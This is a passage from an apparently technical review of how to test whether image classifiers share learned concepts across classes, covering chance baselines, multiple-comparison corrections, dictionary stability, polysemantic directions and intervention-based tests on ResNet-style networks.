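This test showed that larger networks score higher by chance on measures of overall similarity, which explains most of the apparent trend for networks to represent data more alike as they grow. But the networks still agreed to a significant extent on which inputs are close neighbours.

The same idea applies to concept vectors. The entries of the library concept (2, 3, 0, 1) can be ordered in 24 ways. The average cosine between these orderings and the bookshop concept is 0.64, and four orderings reach at least 0.93, the value for the real order. This gives a p-value of 4/24, or about 0.17, so even a cosine of 0.93 is weak evidence of a match in a layer with only four channels. A chance value that high would be far rarer in a layer with 2,048 channels.

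The choice of baseline matters, because each one preserves different properties of the real concepts.

| Baseline | What it preserves | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The number of channels | Ignores offsets and the ban on negative entries |
| Real vectors, entries shuffled | The values in each vector | Breaks up channels that are active for most classes, so chance scores come out too low |
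| Real coefficients, crops shuffled | How often and how strongly each concept occurs | Applies to correlations, not cosines |
| Real concepts from very different classes | Offsets and all other common properties | Some of the pairs may share a feature after all |

For cosine similarities, the last baseline is probably the most useful. If fire engine and dog concepts often reach 0.6, the same score between bookshop and library concepts is unremarkable.

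A researcher can also replace the dictionary with a random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) did this for sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary and describe each activation vector with only a few of its concepts. Dictionaries with partly random directions or activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test that edited the concepts to change the output, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Concepts can therefore look convincing even when training has contributed little to them. If random dictionaries for two classes produced nearly as many matches as the real ones, the real matches would be poor evidence of sharing.

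### Fifty million chances to be wrong

With ten concepts for each of 1,000 classes, there are 49.95 million pairs of concepts from different classes. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 passes the rule, the list will contain about 500 false matches. A threshold of p < 0.05, the usual standard for a single test, would let through about 2.5 million. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about one in a billion. A researcher would need about a billion shuffles for every pair to reach such a low p-value by shuffling.

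Gröger and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best score. They repeat the whole search after each shuffle and record its best score. The real best score must then exceed these chance best scores. They show that, under fairly general conditions, the expected chance best score for *M* comparisons exceeds the average score by no more than a multiple of √(log *M*), so it grows slowly as *M* increases.

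The highest cosine that arises by chance depends on how many dimensions the vectors vary along. Among 50 million pairs of random vectors with positive and negative entries, it would be only about 0.12 if the vectors varied along all 2,048 dimensions, but about 0.7 if they varied along just 50. False matches from searching that many pairs are therefore a serious concern mainly when the vectors vary along few dimensions.

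In a comparison of coefficients, the researcher would shuffle the crops once for the entire library dictionary. Spines and wood would still appear in the same crops, and only their connection with the bookshop concepts would be lost. Shuffling each concept separately would also break up such patterns within the dictionary. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) avoids the equivalent problem by applying the same shuffle to every layer of a network.

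### Directions that join unrelated patterns

Two concepts whose vectors have a cosine of 1 can still be a false match if the vector is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated patterns. The police van direction that Graziani and colleagues found in Inception-V3 also responded to dogs' paws. Suppose that the police logo has the vector (4, 0, 1) and dog fur has the vector (0, 4, 1), which are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.06. Their sum, (4, 4, 2), has a cosine of 0.73 with each, so it responds to both. If an analyst selects this direction once for police vans and once for a dog breed, the two concepts match perfectly, although the patterns behind them have almost nothing in common.

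Clustering the direction's top images, as Graziani and colleagues did, separates the logo from the fur. In the example, the cosine between the two classes' concepts would then fall from 1 to 0.06. They selected one direction for each of three classes, and the directions for "bubble" and "zebra" did not have this problem, since each responded to a single pattern.

A distance threshold controls how finely this clustering divides the images. If the threshold is too low, the method may split a real concept, such as basketball shirts, into red shirts and blue shirts. Another class's shirt concept might then match neither part.

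#### Filters that serve many concepts

An early study, Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* (2018), found the underlying problem in single channels: some filters were the best match for many different concepts. The study tested the filters of AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, on over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. For each concept, it looked for the filter that best located the concept and the filter that best detected its presence. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best at locating at least 20 concepts, and about 15% were each the best at detecting at least 30.

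One filter can be the best match for several concepts partly because there are more concepts than filters. The first layer has 64 filters, and Fong and Vedaldi tested 682 concepts in the location task, so each filter had to be the best for about 11 concepts on average. The best of the 64 filters for a concept may also still be poor at finding it. In the fifth layer, a weighted combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts in the location task and 88% in the detection task.

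Their results also include a more genuine kind of sharing. One filter in the fifth layer responded to animal torsos and helped to represent sheep, cows and horses. These animals have a visible pattern in common, unlike police vans and paws. Whether a direction is polysemantic therefore depends on whether the images that activate it form one group or several, not on how many classes it helps to represent.

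#### Splitting features by how the network computes them

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) forms these groups from the network's internal computation. It starts with a specially trained classifier that typically represents each class by at most five equally weighted features. For each image that activates a feature, the method records which internal units are on or off. Two visual patterns that activate the same feature often do so through different units. The method reduces these records to one number per image, fits several possible groupings and uses a statistical criterion to choose the number of groups. Each class then gets only the part of the feature that its own images show.

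One test of splitting used classifiers trained on a mixture of bird species and car models, which should share few visual concepts. Every feature that had served both birds and cars split cleanly into a bird part and a car part. A second test examined whether splitting improves predictions. It used prediction sets, which are lists of classes long enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. On ImageNet, at a probability of 88%, splitting shortened the lists to 66% of their original length. This suggests that the unsplit features had been adding to the scores of classes that only shared a direction with the right one.

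Birds and cars are an easy case, though, and the method is less certain to separate two patterns as similar as bookshop shelves and library shelves. The classifier also differs from an ordinary ResNet-50. Still, a researcher could apply the same test to a matched pair of CRAFT concepts by comparing the on–off records of their top crops. If the bookshop and library crops formed two separate groups, the match would need further examination.

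### Dictionaries that change from run to run

The same method can produce different dictionaries on different runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Archetypal SAE* by building dictionaries of 2,000 concepts for the vision network DINOv2, changing only the random seed between runs. For each pair of runs, they paired the concepts one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, and reported that average as the stability.

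| Method | Stability | Share of variation in the activations that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, standard version | 0.71 | 84% |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK version | 0.54 | 90% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.93 | 67% |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.93 | 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89% |

Changing 5% or 10% of the data instead of the seed had a similar effect. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no counterpart in another run; the cosine was only 0.58. The network and the class were the same, so the method alone caused this missed match.

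An average stability of about 0.5 could mean that half the concepts return and half are new, which is how Fel and colleagues interpret it as a first approximation, or that every concept returns with a cosine of about 0.5. A strict matching threshold would still find the concepts that return unchanged in the first case, but would find none in the second.

The proposed remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or of cluster centres that stand in for them. This constraint keeps the vectors from drifting into directions that no image produces. The relaxed version in the table allows small deviations from these averages. The two factorisation methods are related to the one in CRAFT, so CRAFT may also be fairly stable, but the test did not include CRAFT's own version or dictionaries for single classes.

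A researcher can measure stability for each class by running the factorisation several times on different halves of its images. This shows how high a match between classes could reasonably get. Let r be the average cosine between a concept and its own counterpart in other runs. If the runs differ only by random deviations perpendicular to the true direction and to one another, then

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_shop × r_lib)

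With r = 0.8 for both classes, a measured cosine of 0.72 is compatible with a true cosine of 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 would reject this match because of noise in the dictionaries. Averaging the matched vectors over many runs reduces the noise, and reporting how often a match recurs shows whether it depends on a particular random seed.

#### Ten concepts for trucks and cars

The size of the dictionary can cause errors even if every run gives the same result. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (July 2026), Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues studied collages of four small photographs from ten object classes, such as cars, trucks and birds. They gave the dictionary ten concepts, so that each could represent one class. To measure how much a concept contributed to the similarity of two collages, they subtracted it from the activation vector and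 recomputed the similarity.

In one example, one collage contained a truck and the other contained a car. Removing "truck" made the collages less similar, even though the truck was one of the things that distinguished them. Roberts and colleagues explain that cars and trucks share wheels, windows and a chassis, and that a dictionary with only ten concepts is too small to represent these separately. They call the effect partly an artefact of the small dictionary, but expect similar blurring in practice because the right dictionary size is hard to determine.

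This blurring can cause either a false match or a missed match. Suppose the vectors for wheels, a cargo bed and a passenger cabin are perpendicular and equally long. If a truck vector is the sum of wheels and cargo bed, and a car vector is the sum of wheels and cabin, their cosine is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, "truck" and "car" match as whole objects, although only their wheels are alike. At 0.6, they don't match, and the shared wheels are missed. A larger dictionary could give each class a separate wheel vector, and these two would match with a cosine of 1. It makes sense to repeat the matching with dictionaries of, say, 10, 25 and 50 concepts per class and see which matches persist.

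Matches can also depend on the layer, so it helps to recover both dictionaries again at other layers and repeat the whole procedure.

### Detecting a concept and encoding it

Up to this point, each concept has had one direction, but it may need two. Doumanoglou and colleagues distinguish the direction along which the network adds a concept to an activation vector from the direction that best detects it there. In the simplest version of their model, the activation vector at one position is

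x = αs + βd

Here s is the concept's encoding direction and α is the concept's strength. The distractor d stands for anything else that varies, such as the lighting or the wood of the shelves, and β is its strength. To read off α, we need a detecting direction w with w · s = 1 and w · d = 0, because then w · x = α. Since w must be perpendicular to d, it equals s only in special cases.

Suppose the network encodes book spines the same way for bookshops and libraries, but the distractors differ. The detecting directions in the table are the shortest that satisfy both conditions.

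| | Bookshop | Library | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding direction | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Distractor | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Detecting direction | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 |

For a bookshop crop with α = 2 and β = 3, the activation vector is (5, 3, 0). The encoding direction gives a score of 5, which mixes spines with the distractor, but the detecting direction gives the correct value of 2.

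Comparing encoding directions gives a perfect match, but comparing detecting directions may miss it. Comparing detecting directions can also produce a false match. The direction (1, −1, 0) also detects a concept with the encoding direction (1, 0, 2), whose cosine with (1, 0, 0) is only 0.45, so two concepts could match perfectly on their detecting directions even though the network encodes them quite differently.

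Whether a vector is a detecting or an encoding direction depends on the method that produced it. A concept activation vector from a linear classifier approximates a detecting direction. The difference between the average activation vectors for images with and without a concept estimates an encoding direction, and so do the rows of W in CRAFT. A low cosine between a linear classifier's vector for one class and a CRAFT vector for another is therefore weak evidence that the concepts differ, because the two vectors are of different kinds.

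If only the detecting direction is available, a researcher can estimate the encoding direction from the scores z = w · x:

s ≈ cov(x, z) / var(z)

This measures how much each channel changes when the score rises by one. The estimate is correct if the concept varies independently of everything else in the images. Because concepts often exclude one another (a patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree), Doumanoglou and colleagues compute the estimate only from patches that contain the concept. This reduces the problem but may not help with book spines and wood, which can vary together even among crops that all contain books. A researcher who has both directions for each class can report two cosines for each pair of classes and investigate any pair for which they differ substantially.

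### Matches that never appear

Someone can find false matches by inspecting the list of matches, but finding missed matches requires separate tests because they aren't on the list.

#### One concept split in two

One bookshop concept for books can correspond to several library concepts, just as one concept for a dog's ears and snout corresponded to two. The more finely the library dictionary divides books, the weaker each match becomes. If the bookshop vector is the sum of four perpendicular library vectors of equal length, its cosine with each is 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 would then find no match in the library, even though the four library vectors together make up the bookshop vector.

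To detect a split without any crops, the researcher can try to rebuild the bookshop vector v from the whole library dictionary:

v ≈ c_1 W_1 + c_2 W_2 + … + c_25 W_25, with no negative weights

If the weighted sum of library concepts has a cosine near 1 with the bookshop concept v, and only two or three weights are large, those library concepts together match v. This test also needs a baseline, because a larger set of vectors can approximate more vectors by chance. In 2,048 dimensions, 25 random directions, with weights of either sign, rebuild an unrelated vector with a cosine of about 0.11. If the vectors occupy only 50 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.7. The researcher should also try rebuilding library concepts from bookshop concepts, since the bookshop dictionary may be the one that divides a concept more finely.

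#### A threshold that is too strict

Stricter thresholds remove false matches but also remove real ones. In the earlier model, each class's vector combines a shared part with a class-specific part. A threshold of 0.9 then rejects any pair whose class-specific parts are more than a third as long as the shared part.

The next table uses invented rates to show what is at stake. It assumes that 10,000 of the 49.95 million pairs are real matches.

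| Threshold | Real matches found | False matches | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: finds 90%, accepts 1 unrelated pair in 1,000 | 9,000 | 49,940 | 15% |
| Medium: finds 75%, accepts 1 in 10,000 | 7,500 | 4,994 | 60% |
| Strict: finds 50%, accepts 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 499 | 91% |

The strict list is suitable for showing examples of shared concepts, since few of its matches will be wrong. But it would undercount the concepts two classes share, because it misses half the real matches.

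Researchers can estimate the false-match rate by comparing concepts from unrelated classes. They can estimate the missed-match rate by splitting one class's images in half and building a dictionary from each half, since the concepts in the two dictionaries should match. If only 60% of the bookshop concepts match their counterparts from the other half, the rule will probably miss at least 40% of the concepts that bookshops share with libraries. Publishing both rates and the number of matches at several thresholds would let readers choose their own threshold.

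#### A concept too weak to extract

A feature can also be missing from one dictionary. Factorisation reduces the total squared error, so a concept gets its own vector only if that lowers the error enough. Books appear in many photographs of desks, but often as a small stack in a corner. Suppose they appear in every bookshop crop but in only 5% of desk crops, at half the strength. Their contribution to the squared activations for desks is then 0.05 × 0.5² = 1.25% of their contribution for bookshops. The 25 vectors in the desk dictionary may all represent other things, such as drawers, lamps and screens, leaving none for books.

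Matches can be missed even when the dictionaries reconstruct the data well. In a test on artificial data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four leading types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variation. If two dictionaries each independently recovered 9% of the features, a shared feature would appear in both less than 1% of the time. The rate is probably higher for CRAFT, which works differently, and for prominent features, which should be easier to recover.

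Fel and colleagues ran a similar test on images, using collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20. For each object, they looked for the single concept whose coefficient best indicated whether the object was present. With ResNet-50 activations, semi-non-negative factorisation reached an average accuracy of 83%, and the relaxed archetypal autoencoder reached 96%. Always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time with a set of 20 objects and 56% with a set of 9, which makes the 83% less impressive. Factorisation can evidently fail to isolate an object even when the dictionary has exactly one concept per object.

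To look for the missing concept in the desk images, the researcher can add the bookshop's book vector to the desk dictionary as a fixed 26th concept, recompute the coefficients for desk crops not used in the factorisation, and measure how much the error falls. Any added vector will reduce the error somewhat, so the comparison should include vectors from classes unrelated to desks. If the book vector reduces the error much more than these do, and its highest coefficients fall on the crops with books, the desk images contain the bookshop's book direction even though the desk dictionary has no such concept.

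## Whether the classifier uses a matched concept in the same way for each class

A bookshop concept and a library concept can match correctly, and "rows of spines" can be the right name for both, even if the classifier relies on spines for only one of the classes. A pattern in the photograph can fail to affect the score, and this can happen at two points between the photograph and the score.

A pattern can fail to reach the activation vectors. In the pink-square experiment by Kondapaneni and colleagues, the activations of the network that did not need the square could not predict the other network's square concept. A pattern can also reach the activation vectors and have no effect on the output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a case from particle physics. The network's activations contained readable information about data quality, but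 removing or strengthening this information did not change its estimate of direction. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues suggest that a grass concept may help to describe the activations for photographs of St Bernards without helping the network to recognise the breed.

### Two close vectors that favour opposite classes

The bookshop concept a = (3, 2, 0, 1) and the library concept b = (2, 3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.93. Suppose the last layer's weights are (1, 0, 0, 0.5) for "bookshop" and (−0.5, 1.5, 0, 0) for "library". Concept a then adds 3×1 + 1×0.5 = 3.5 to the bookshop logit of a crop in which its coefficient is 1. The other values follow in the same way:

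| Concept | Added to bookshop logit | Added to library logit | Class it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.5 | 1.5 | Bookshop, by 2 |
| b | 2.5 | 3.5 | Library, by 1 |

The two concepts match closely but favour opposite classes. We can split them into a common part, (2.5, 2.5, 0, 1), and a difference, (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), which is added to the common part to give a and subtracted from it to give b. The common part has a length of 3.67 and raises both logits by similar amounts, 3 and 2.5. The difference has a length of only 0.71, but adding it raises the bookshop logit by 0.5 and lowers the library logit by 1. The cosine therefore depends mostly on the common part, even though the choice between the classes depends mostly on the difference. This is a realistic concern for similar classes, because training favours weights that respond to the small differences between them.

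Even the 1.5 that a adds to the library logit may not favour "library" overall, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same number to all 1,000 logits changes no probability. If a adds 2 to the average logit, "library" loses 0.5 relative to the average, and removing a would restore it. It is therefore best to subtract the average over all classes before calling a contribution positive or negative. This subtraction does not change the comparison between bookshop and library.

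### Measures of concept importance

The LENS Project reports two numbers relevant to how the classifier uses a concept, one of which is the cosine between the concept vector and a class's weight vector. For concept a, the cosine is 0.84 with "bookshop" and 0.25 with "library", which agrees with the table. For concept b, it is 0.60 and 0.59, so b appears to support both classes equally, but b adds 1 more to the library logit. The cosine does not reflect this difference because it ignores vector length, and the library weight vector is longer.

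The other number is the concept's share of the class's summed logits. Equal shares can stand for unequal amounts. For example, 30% of an average logit of 20 is 6, but 30% of 12 is 3.6. The share also combines how often the concept occurs with how strongly the class's weights respond to it. Spines could have a smaller share for "library" just because many library photographs show reading rooms. A share for "bookshop" also doesn't measure what the same concept adds to the "library" logit.

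CRAFT originally used total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. Fel and colleagues multiply the coefficients of an image by many sets of random numbers, rebuild the activation vector each time, and record how much the class score varies. The index of a concept is the share of this variation that would remain, on average, if all the other coefficients stayed fixed. It includes the concept's interactions with other concepts. At a linear last layer there are no interactions, and if the random numbers are independent and vary equally, the index reduces to

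S_j = c_j² / (c_1² + c_2² + …)

where c_j is the amount that concept *j* adds to the logit. Squaring removes the sign, as these invented numbers show:

| Concept in a bookshop image | Added to the logit | Share of the sum | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spines | 4 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Wooden shelves | 2 | 50% | 0.17 |
| Reading desks | −2 | −50% | 0.17 |

Desks count against "bookshop" here, but they have the same Sobol index as the shelves. A concept could therefore have the same index for two classes while supporting one and counting against the other. For this reason, *Contrastive Concept Importance* replaces Sobol indices with a signed measure.

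Fel and colleagues (2023) show that these measures all follow one scheme. Each changes the concept coefficients, rebuilds the activation vector from them, feeds it into the rest of the network, and measures the effect on the output. The measures differ in how they change the coefficients. TCAV takes a tiny step, Sobol indices use random masks, and occlusion sets one coefficient to zero. Integrated gradients, the signed measure, adds up a concept's effect as all coefficients grow together from zero to their actual values.

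The framework also measures a concept's importance in individual images, which an average over a class can hide. Fel and colleagues call a concept prevalent if it is often the most important one in an image, and reliable if the network usually classifies such images correctly. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The concept of a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. The network also classified an orange as a lemon because of the fruits' shared peel texture. Comparing a matched concept's prevalence and reliability in each class would be more informative than comparing its average importance.

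### Why importance is exact only at the last layer

At the pooled layer of a ResNet-50, the logit splits into one term per concept. Occlusion and integrated gradients both return a concept's term exactly, provided that "no concept" means a coefficient of zero. Fel and colleagues prove that occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient times input and RISE are all optimal at this layer. No order of deleting concepts lowers the class score faster than the order these measures give.

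The exactness applies only to the rebuilt activation vector. In the same study, non-negative factorisation had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 for ResNet-50, averaged over ten classes. Part of every logit therefore comes from activations that no concept describes. At the last layer, a researcher can calculate that part of the logit by multiplying the unexplained activations by the class's weights, and can report it next to the concepts. If it separates bookshops from libraries better than any concept does, the dictionary has missed the main difference between the two classes.

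The outputs of earlier layers pass through further steps that set negative numbers to zero, so contributions no longer add up. Suppose a later unit adds the strengths of spines and wood, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. With a strength of 1 each, its output is 1. Removing either concept lowers the output to 0, so occlusion credits each with 1, although the total to be divided is only 1. Integrated gradients gives each 0.5. Both answers are reasonable, since occlusion measures what happens if one concept disappears, while integrated gradients divides the output fairly between the two.

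Fel and colleagues say that gradients also become noisier further from the output, which particularly affects TCAV scores. They later compared eight importance measures on four successive blocks of a ResNet-50 and found that the measures generally became more faithful towards the end of the network. This favours the last layer for measuring how the classifier uses a concept, even though concepts from different patterns are more likely to blend there.

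### Covering, removing and adding a concept

Importance measures predict the effect of a change, while interventions test it by making the change and recording the result. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares suppressing a feature to geneticists' knockout experiments, which disable a gene to find out what it does. Researchers can suppress a concept in an image classifier in several ways, which can give different results for the same concept.

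Consider the library shelf with the activation vector (5, 5, 0, 2), the sum of a and b. With the weights above and no constants, the classifier narrowly misclassifies it as a bookshop. Assume that covering the shelf changes its activation vector to that of a bare wall, (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Intervention | Bookshop logit | Library logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 |
| Cover the shelf | 1.5 | 1 |
| Set the coefficient of a to zero | 2.5 | 3.5 |
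| Remove everything along the direction of a | −0.75 | 2.1 |
| Add a once more | 9.5 | 6.5 |

#### Covering pixels

Covering the shelf lowers the two logits by 4.5 and 4, as if the concept served both classes about equally. But the cover changes much more than concept a. If v is the concept's direction with length 1, and Δ is the activation vector before covering minus the one after, the drop in the logit of class *k* is

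w_k · Δ = (Δ · v)(w_k · v) + w_k · (the rest of Δ)

Only the first term is due to the concept. In the example, it lowers the bookshop logit by 5.25 and the library logit by 2.25. The rest of the change raises the bookshop logit by 0.75 and lowers the library logit by another 1.75. The total drops are therefore 4.5 and 4.0, which makes the concept's effects look more equal than they are.

This is why the covering test by Graziani and colleagues cannot isolate a direction. They hid the pixels where a concept's map exceeded its 80th percentile, and counted a class as affected if performance worsened on at least 80% of the data. Hiding one concept affected about 400 classes, and hiding five affected 962.

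The masks may also harm recognition simply because they cover so much of the image. If the percentile refers to each image separately, one mask covers a fifth of the picture and five masks without overlap would cover all of it, so it would be surprising if the network still recognised many classes. Graziani and colleagues give no result for random regions of the same size, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from the concepts. Still, if hiding a fifth of the pixels is enough to harm recognition of 400 classes, the regions probably contain something important.

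A cleaner test would be to remove the concept from the picture and leave the rest intact. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compared photographs of a class before and after a concept was removed. Larger drops in the concept's measured importance tended to accompany larger drops in the probability of the class, with a rank correlation of 0.656. Importance scores therefore broadly agree with the effects of editing the picture, but the correlation is too weak to settle any single case.

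#### Removing a direction

Setting the coefficient of a to zero corrects the prediction from "bookshop" to "library". Setting the coefficient of b to zero instead increases the lead of "bookshop" from 1 to 2, even though the two concepts have nearly the same direction.

Projection is a more drastic change because it removes everything along the direction of a. Since b is so close to a, projection also removes most of b, and the bookshop logit falls by 6.75 instead of 3.5. The first entry of the activation vector also becomes −0.79, a value that ResNet-50 cannot produce at this layer. But projection works on the original activation vector, so it avoids the reconstruction error. *Contrastive Concept Importance* reports both versions, which is sensible because they have different weaknesses.

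#### Adding a direction

Removing a concept tests whether the classifier needs it to predict a class. Adding the concept to images of another class tests whether it can shift the classifier's output towards the first class. At the last layer, adding *a* raises the bookshop logit by 3.5 and the library logit by 1.5 for every image, so the test only gives new information about the prediction. At earlier layers, the effect can depend on what else the picture contains. The amount added should stay within the range of coefficients in real photographs, because adding enough of almost any direction will change the prediction.

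The sign of a matched vector also matters. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that matching often treats a vector and its opposite as equally good, although the two have different effects in an intervention. In one check on a small artificial network, the matched vector pointed the wrong way. Adding it pushed the output into a range that the network sets to zero, so a real feature had a measured effect of exactly 0. CRAFT avoids this problem because its vectors have no negative entries, but the problem could affect subspaces that researchers match by Grassmann distance.

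### Tracing a concept through the layers

Two classes might have the same wheel concept near the output but build it from different things, such as tyres and asphalt for one class and dark circles for the other. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, present a method for tracing how a network builds its concepts. For one class at a time, it produces a graph whose nodes are concepts at several layers and whose links show how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one:

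1. Divide each image into segments based on the network's own activations, starting at the last chosen layer and subdividing the segments at each earlier one.
2. Pass the segments through the network and cluster their activation vectors with k-means. The cluster centres at each layer are the concepts.
3. For an earlier and a later concept, compute a CAV for the earlier one. Take the segments that belong to the later concept, move their earlier activations a tiny step along the CAV, and check whether the later activations come closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the link is the fraction of segments for which they do.

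In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", a wheel concept and an asphalt concept combine into "wheel on the road". At the last layer, one concept covers tow trucks and another covers their surroundings, including roads, trees and people, and both strongly affect the class. On average, the networks in the study ended with about two concepts per class, typically one for the object and one for the background.

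Kowal and colleagues tested whether the concepts matter by subtracting a randomly chosen concept at each of four layers, for 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. They also examined a photograph of a tricycle that a ResNet-50 had classified as a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebar were closer to concepts from the tricycle graph, but from the second layer onwards the collapsible hood and background were closer to rickshaw concepts. This suggests that the hood caused the confusion, rather than the wheels, which the two classes probably share.

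For a matched pair, a researcher could build a graph for each class and compare the parts that lead to the two concepts. If both wheel concepts depend on tyres and asphalt to similar degrees, the match becomes more convincing. However, the researcher would also have to match the earlier concepts, which can introduce more errors. The links also record only how often a step helps, not how much, so a weak but consistent contribution can look as important as a strong one.

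### A full test for one shared concept

No single measure settles whether two classes use a concept in the same way, but a researcher can combine several in one experiment. For spines in bookshops and libraries, it could proceed as follows:

1. **Set images aside.** Build the dictionaries and choose the matched pair without using the test images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, which gives an accuracy of 80% a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Changes in logits, measured on the same images before and after the intervention, are more sensitive.
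2. **Check presence.** Confirm that the concept has high coefficients in test images of both classes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a learned dictionary may not contain the concept a researcher wants to test, and a removal would then have no effect for an uninteresting reason.
3. **Make the same change in both classes.** Remove the bookshop vector from the images of both classes, and then do the same with the library vector. If each class loses only its own vector, a difference in the results could come from the vectors instead of the classes.
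4. **Repeat the change with controls.** Use random directions, and other concepts with similar coefficients.
5. **Record both logits for every image,** along with new confusions between the two classes and any predictions that move to a third class.

In 2,048 dimensions, an activation vector typically has only about 2% of its length along a random direction, so projecting out one of the random directions in step 4 removes almost nothing, and any real concept will appear important by comparison. A fairer control moves the activation vector along the random direction by the same distance as removing the concept did. Removing other concepts from the same dictionary is a stricter control, because they also lie in directions that the network uses.

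With the average over all classes subtracted, the results for one vector could fall into several patterns:

| Effect on bookshop logit | Effect on library logit | Use of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls by a similar amount | Separates both classes from others, but not from each other |
| Falls | Hardly changes | Supports "bookshop" only |
| Falls | Rises | Separates bookshops from libraries |
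| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Present but unused |

Only the first pattern supports the claim that the classifier uses the concept in the same way for both classes. If this pattern occurs, a classifier with the concept removed should confuse bookshops and libraries about as often as before, but misclassify more images of both as other classes, such as toyshops.

At the last layer, removing one direction changes the two logits in the same proportion for every image, because only the direction's coefficient varies. Removing a direction is more informative at earlier layers, where the proportion can differ between images. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts in models that respond to text prompts, and found that the removal rarely had one consistent effect on the logits. Image classifiers may behave differently,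 but researchers should report the spread of the effects as well as the average.

### Experiments that ran parts of this test

The closest published example is the "Tower Feature" in *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025). Flovik adapted a ResNet-18 to ten ImageNet classes and trained one sparse autoencoder on its pooled activations, so all the classes shared a dictionary. The Tower Feature was often active for churches and for tower-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps, left accuracy for churches largely unchanged, and slightly raised accuracy for chain saws. Strengthening it raised accuracy for petrol pumps.

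Both classes therefore share the feature but depend on it to different degrees. Flovik suggests that the classifier can still recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass and steeples. This is plausible, but accuracy alone can't confirm it. The church logit may have started higher and fallen by the same amount as the petrol pump logit, in which case the classifier uses towers in the same way for both classes. Recording both logits would have shown which explanation was right.

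The intervention is also less precise than removing a direction. It shrinks each last-layer weight in proportion to the size of the feature's entry for that channel, ignoring the sign. An image with activations (2, 2) has no component along the direction (1, −1), but this edit would still change its logits. Such changes may account for some of the effect on chain saws, although Flovik attributes the effect to a negative association the network has learned.

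*Contrastive Concept Importance* directly measures how much each concept in a class's ten-concept dictionary adds to that class's logit and to a rival class's logit. The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and several important beagle concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled. One concept favoured the foxhound. More of the same concepts favoured the beagle when the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often. Whether the same network uses the same concept to tell two classes apart therefore depends on the pair.

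Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the top two concepts in the contrastive ranking changed the margin between the classes more than removing two random concepts did. For the beagle and the foxhound, removing the top two also changed how strongly the network favoured dogs over everything else, which supports the idea that these concepts represent dogs in general. But the concepts all come from the first class's dictionary, so the experiment covers only half of the crossed design in step 3.

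Confusions between classes are easier to analyse when the classes share a concept dictionary. *FaCT* (2025) examines an image on which its model confuses basketball and volleyball, and finds that concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contribute to both logits. For the same confusion in a ResNet-50, CRAFT returned a separate floor concept for each class and did not connect the two.

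*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) has the most thorough controls. Sharma selected eight features from a classifier that distinguishes 70 aircraft families and tested each on the 50 test-image patches that activated it most. One test compared blurring the patch with blurring a random patch. The other compared setting the feature to zero with suppressing a random feature, and with passing the activations through the autoencoder unchanged, which measures the reconstruction error. In each case, Sharma recorded the correct class's logit, its lead over the highest logit among the other classes, and the share of predictions that changed.

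Some of these features are good candidates for a test of shared use. One responds mainly to flap track fairings, the housings under an aircraft's wings, and only 36% of its top patches come from the Airbus A330. Splitting the patches by aircraft family would show whether suppressing the feature harms classification equally for each family. But windows on airliners and windows on business jets activate two different features, so a concept that looks shared to a person might not be a shared feature in the dictionary.

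| Study | Controls | Results recorded | Missing for a test of shared use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Random directions | Accuracy for one class | The second class |
| Flovik | None for the tower feature | Accuracy for every class | Logits of both classes |
| *Contrastive Concept Importance* | Random and standard rankings | Both logits and the margin | The second class's concepts; new confusions |
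| Sharma | Random patches and features; reconstruction | Correct class's logit, lead, changed predictions | A comparison between classes |

### Snow, grass and other shared backgrounds

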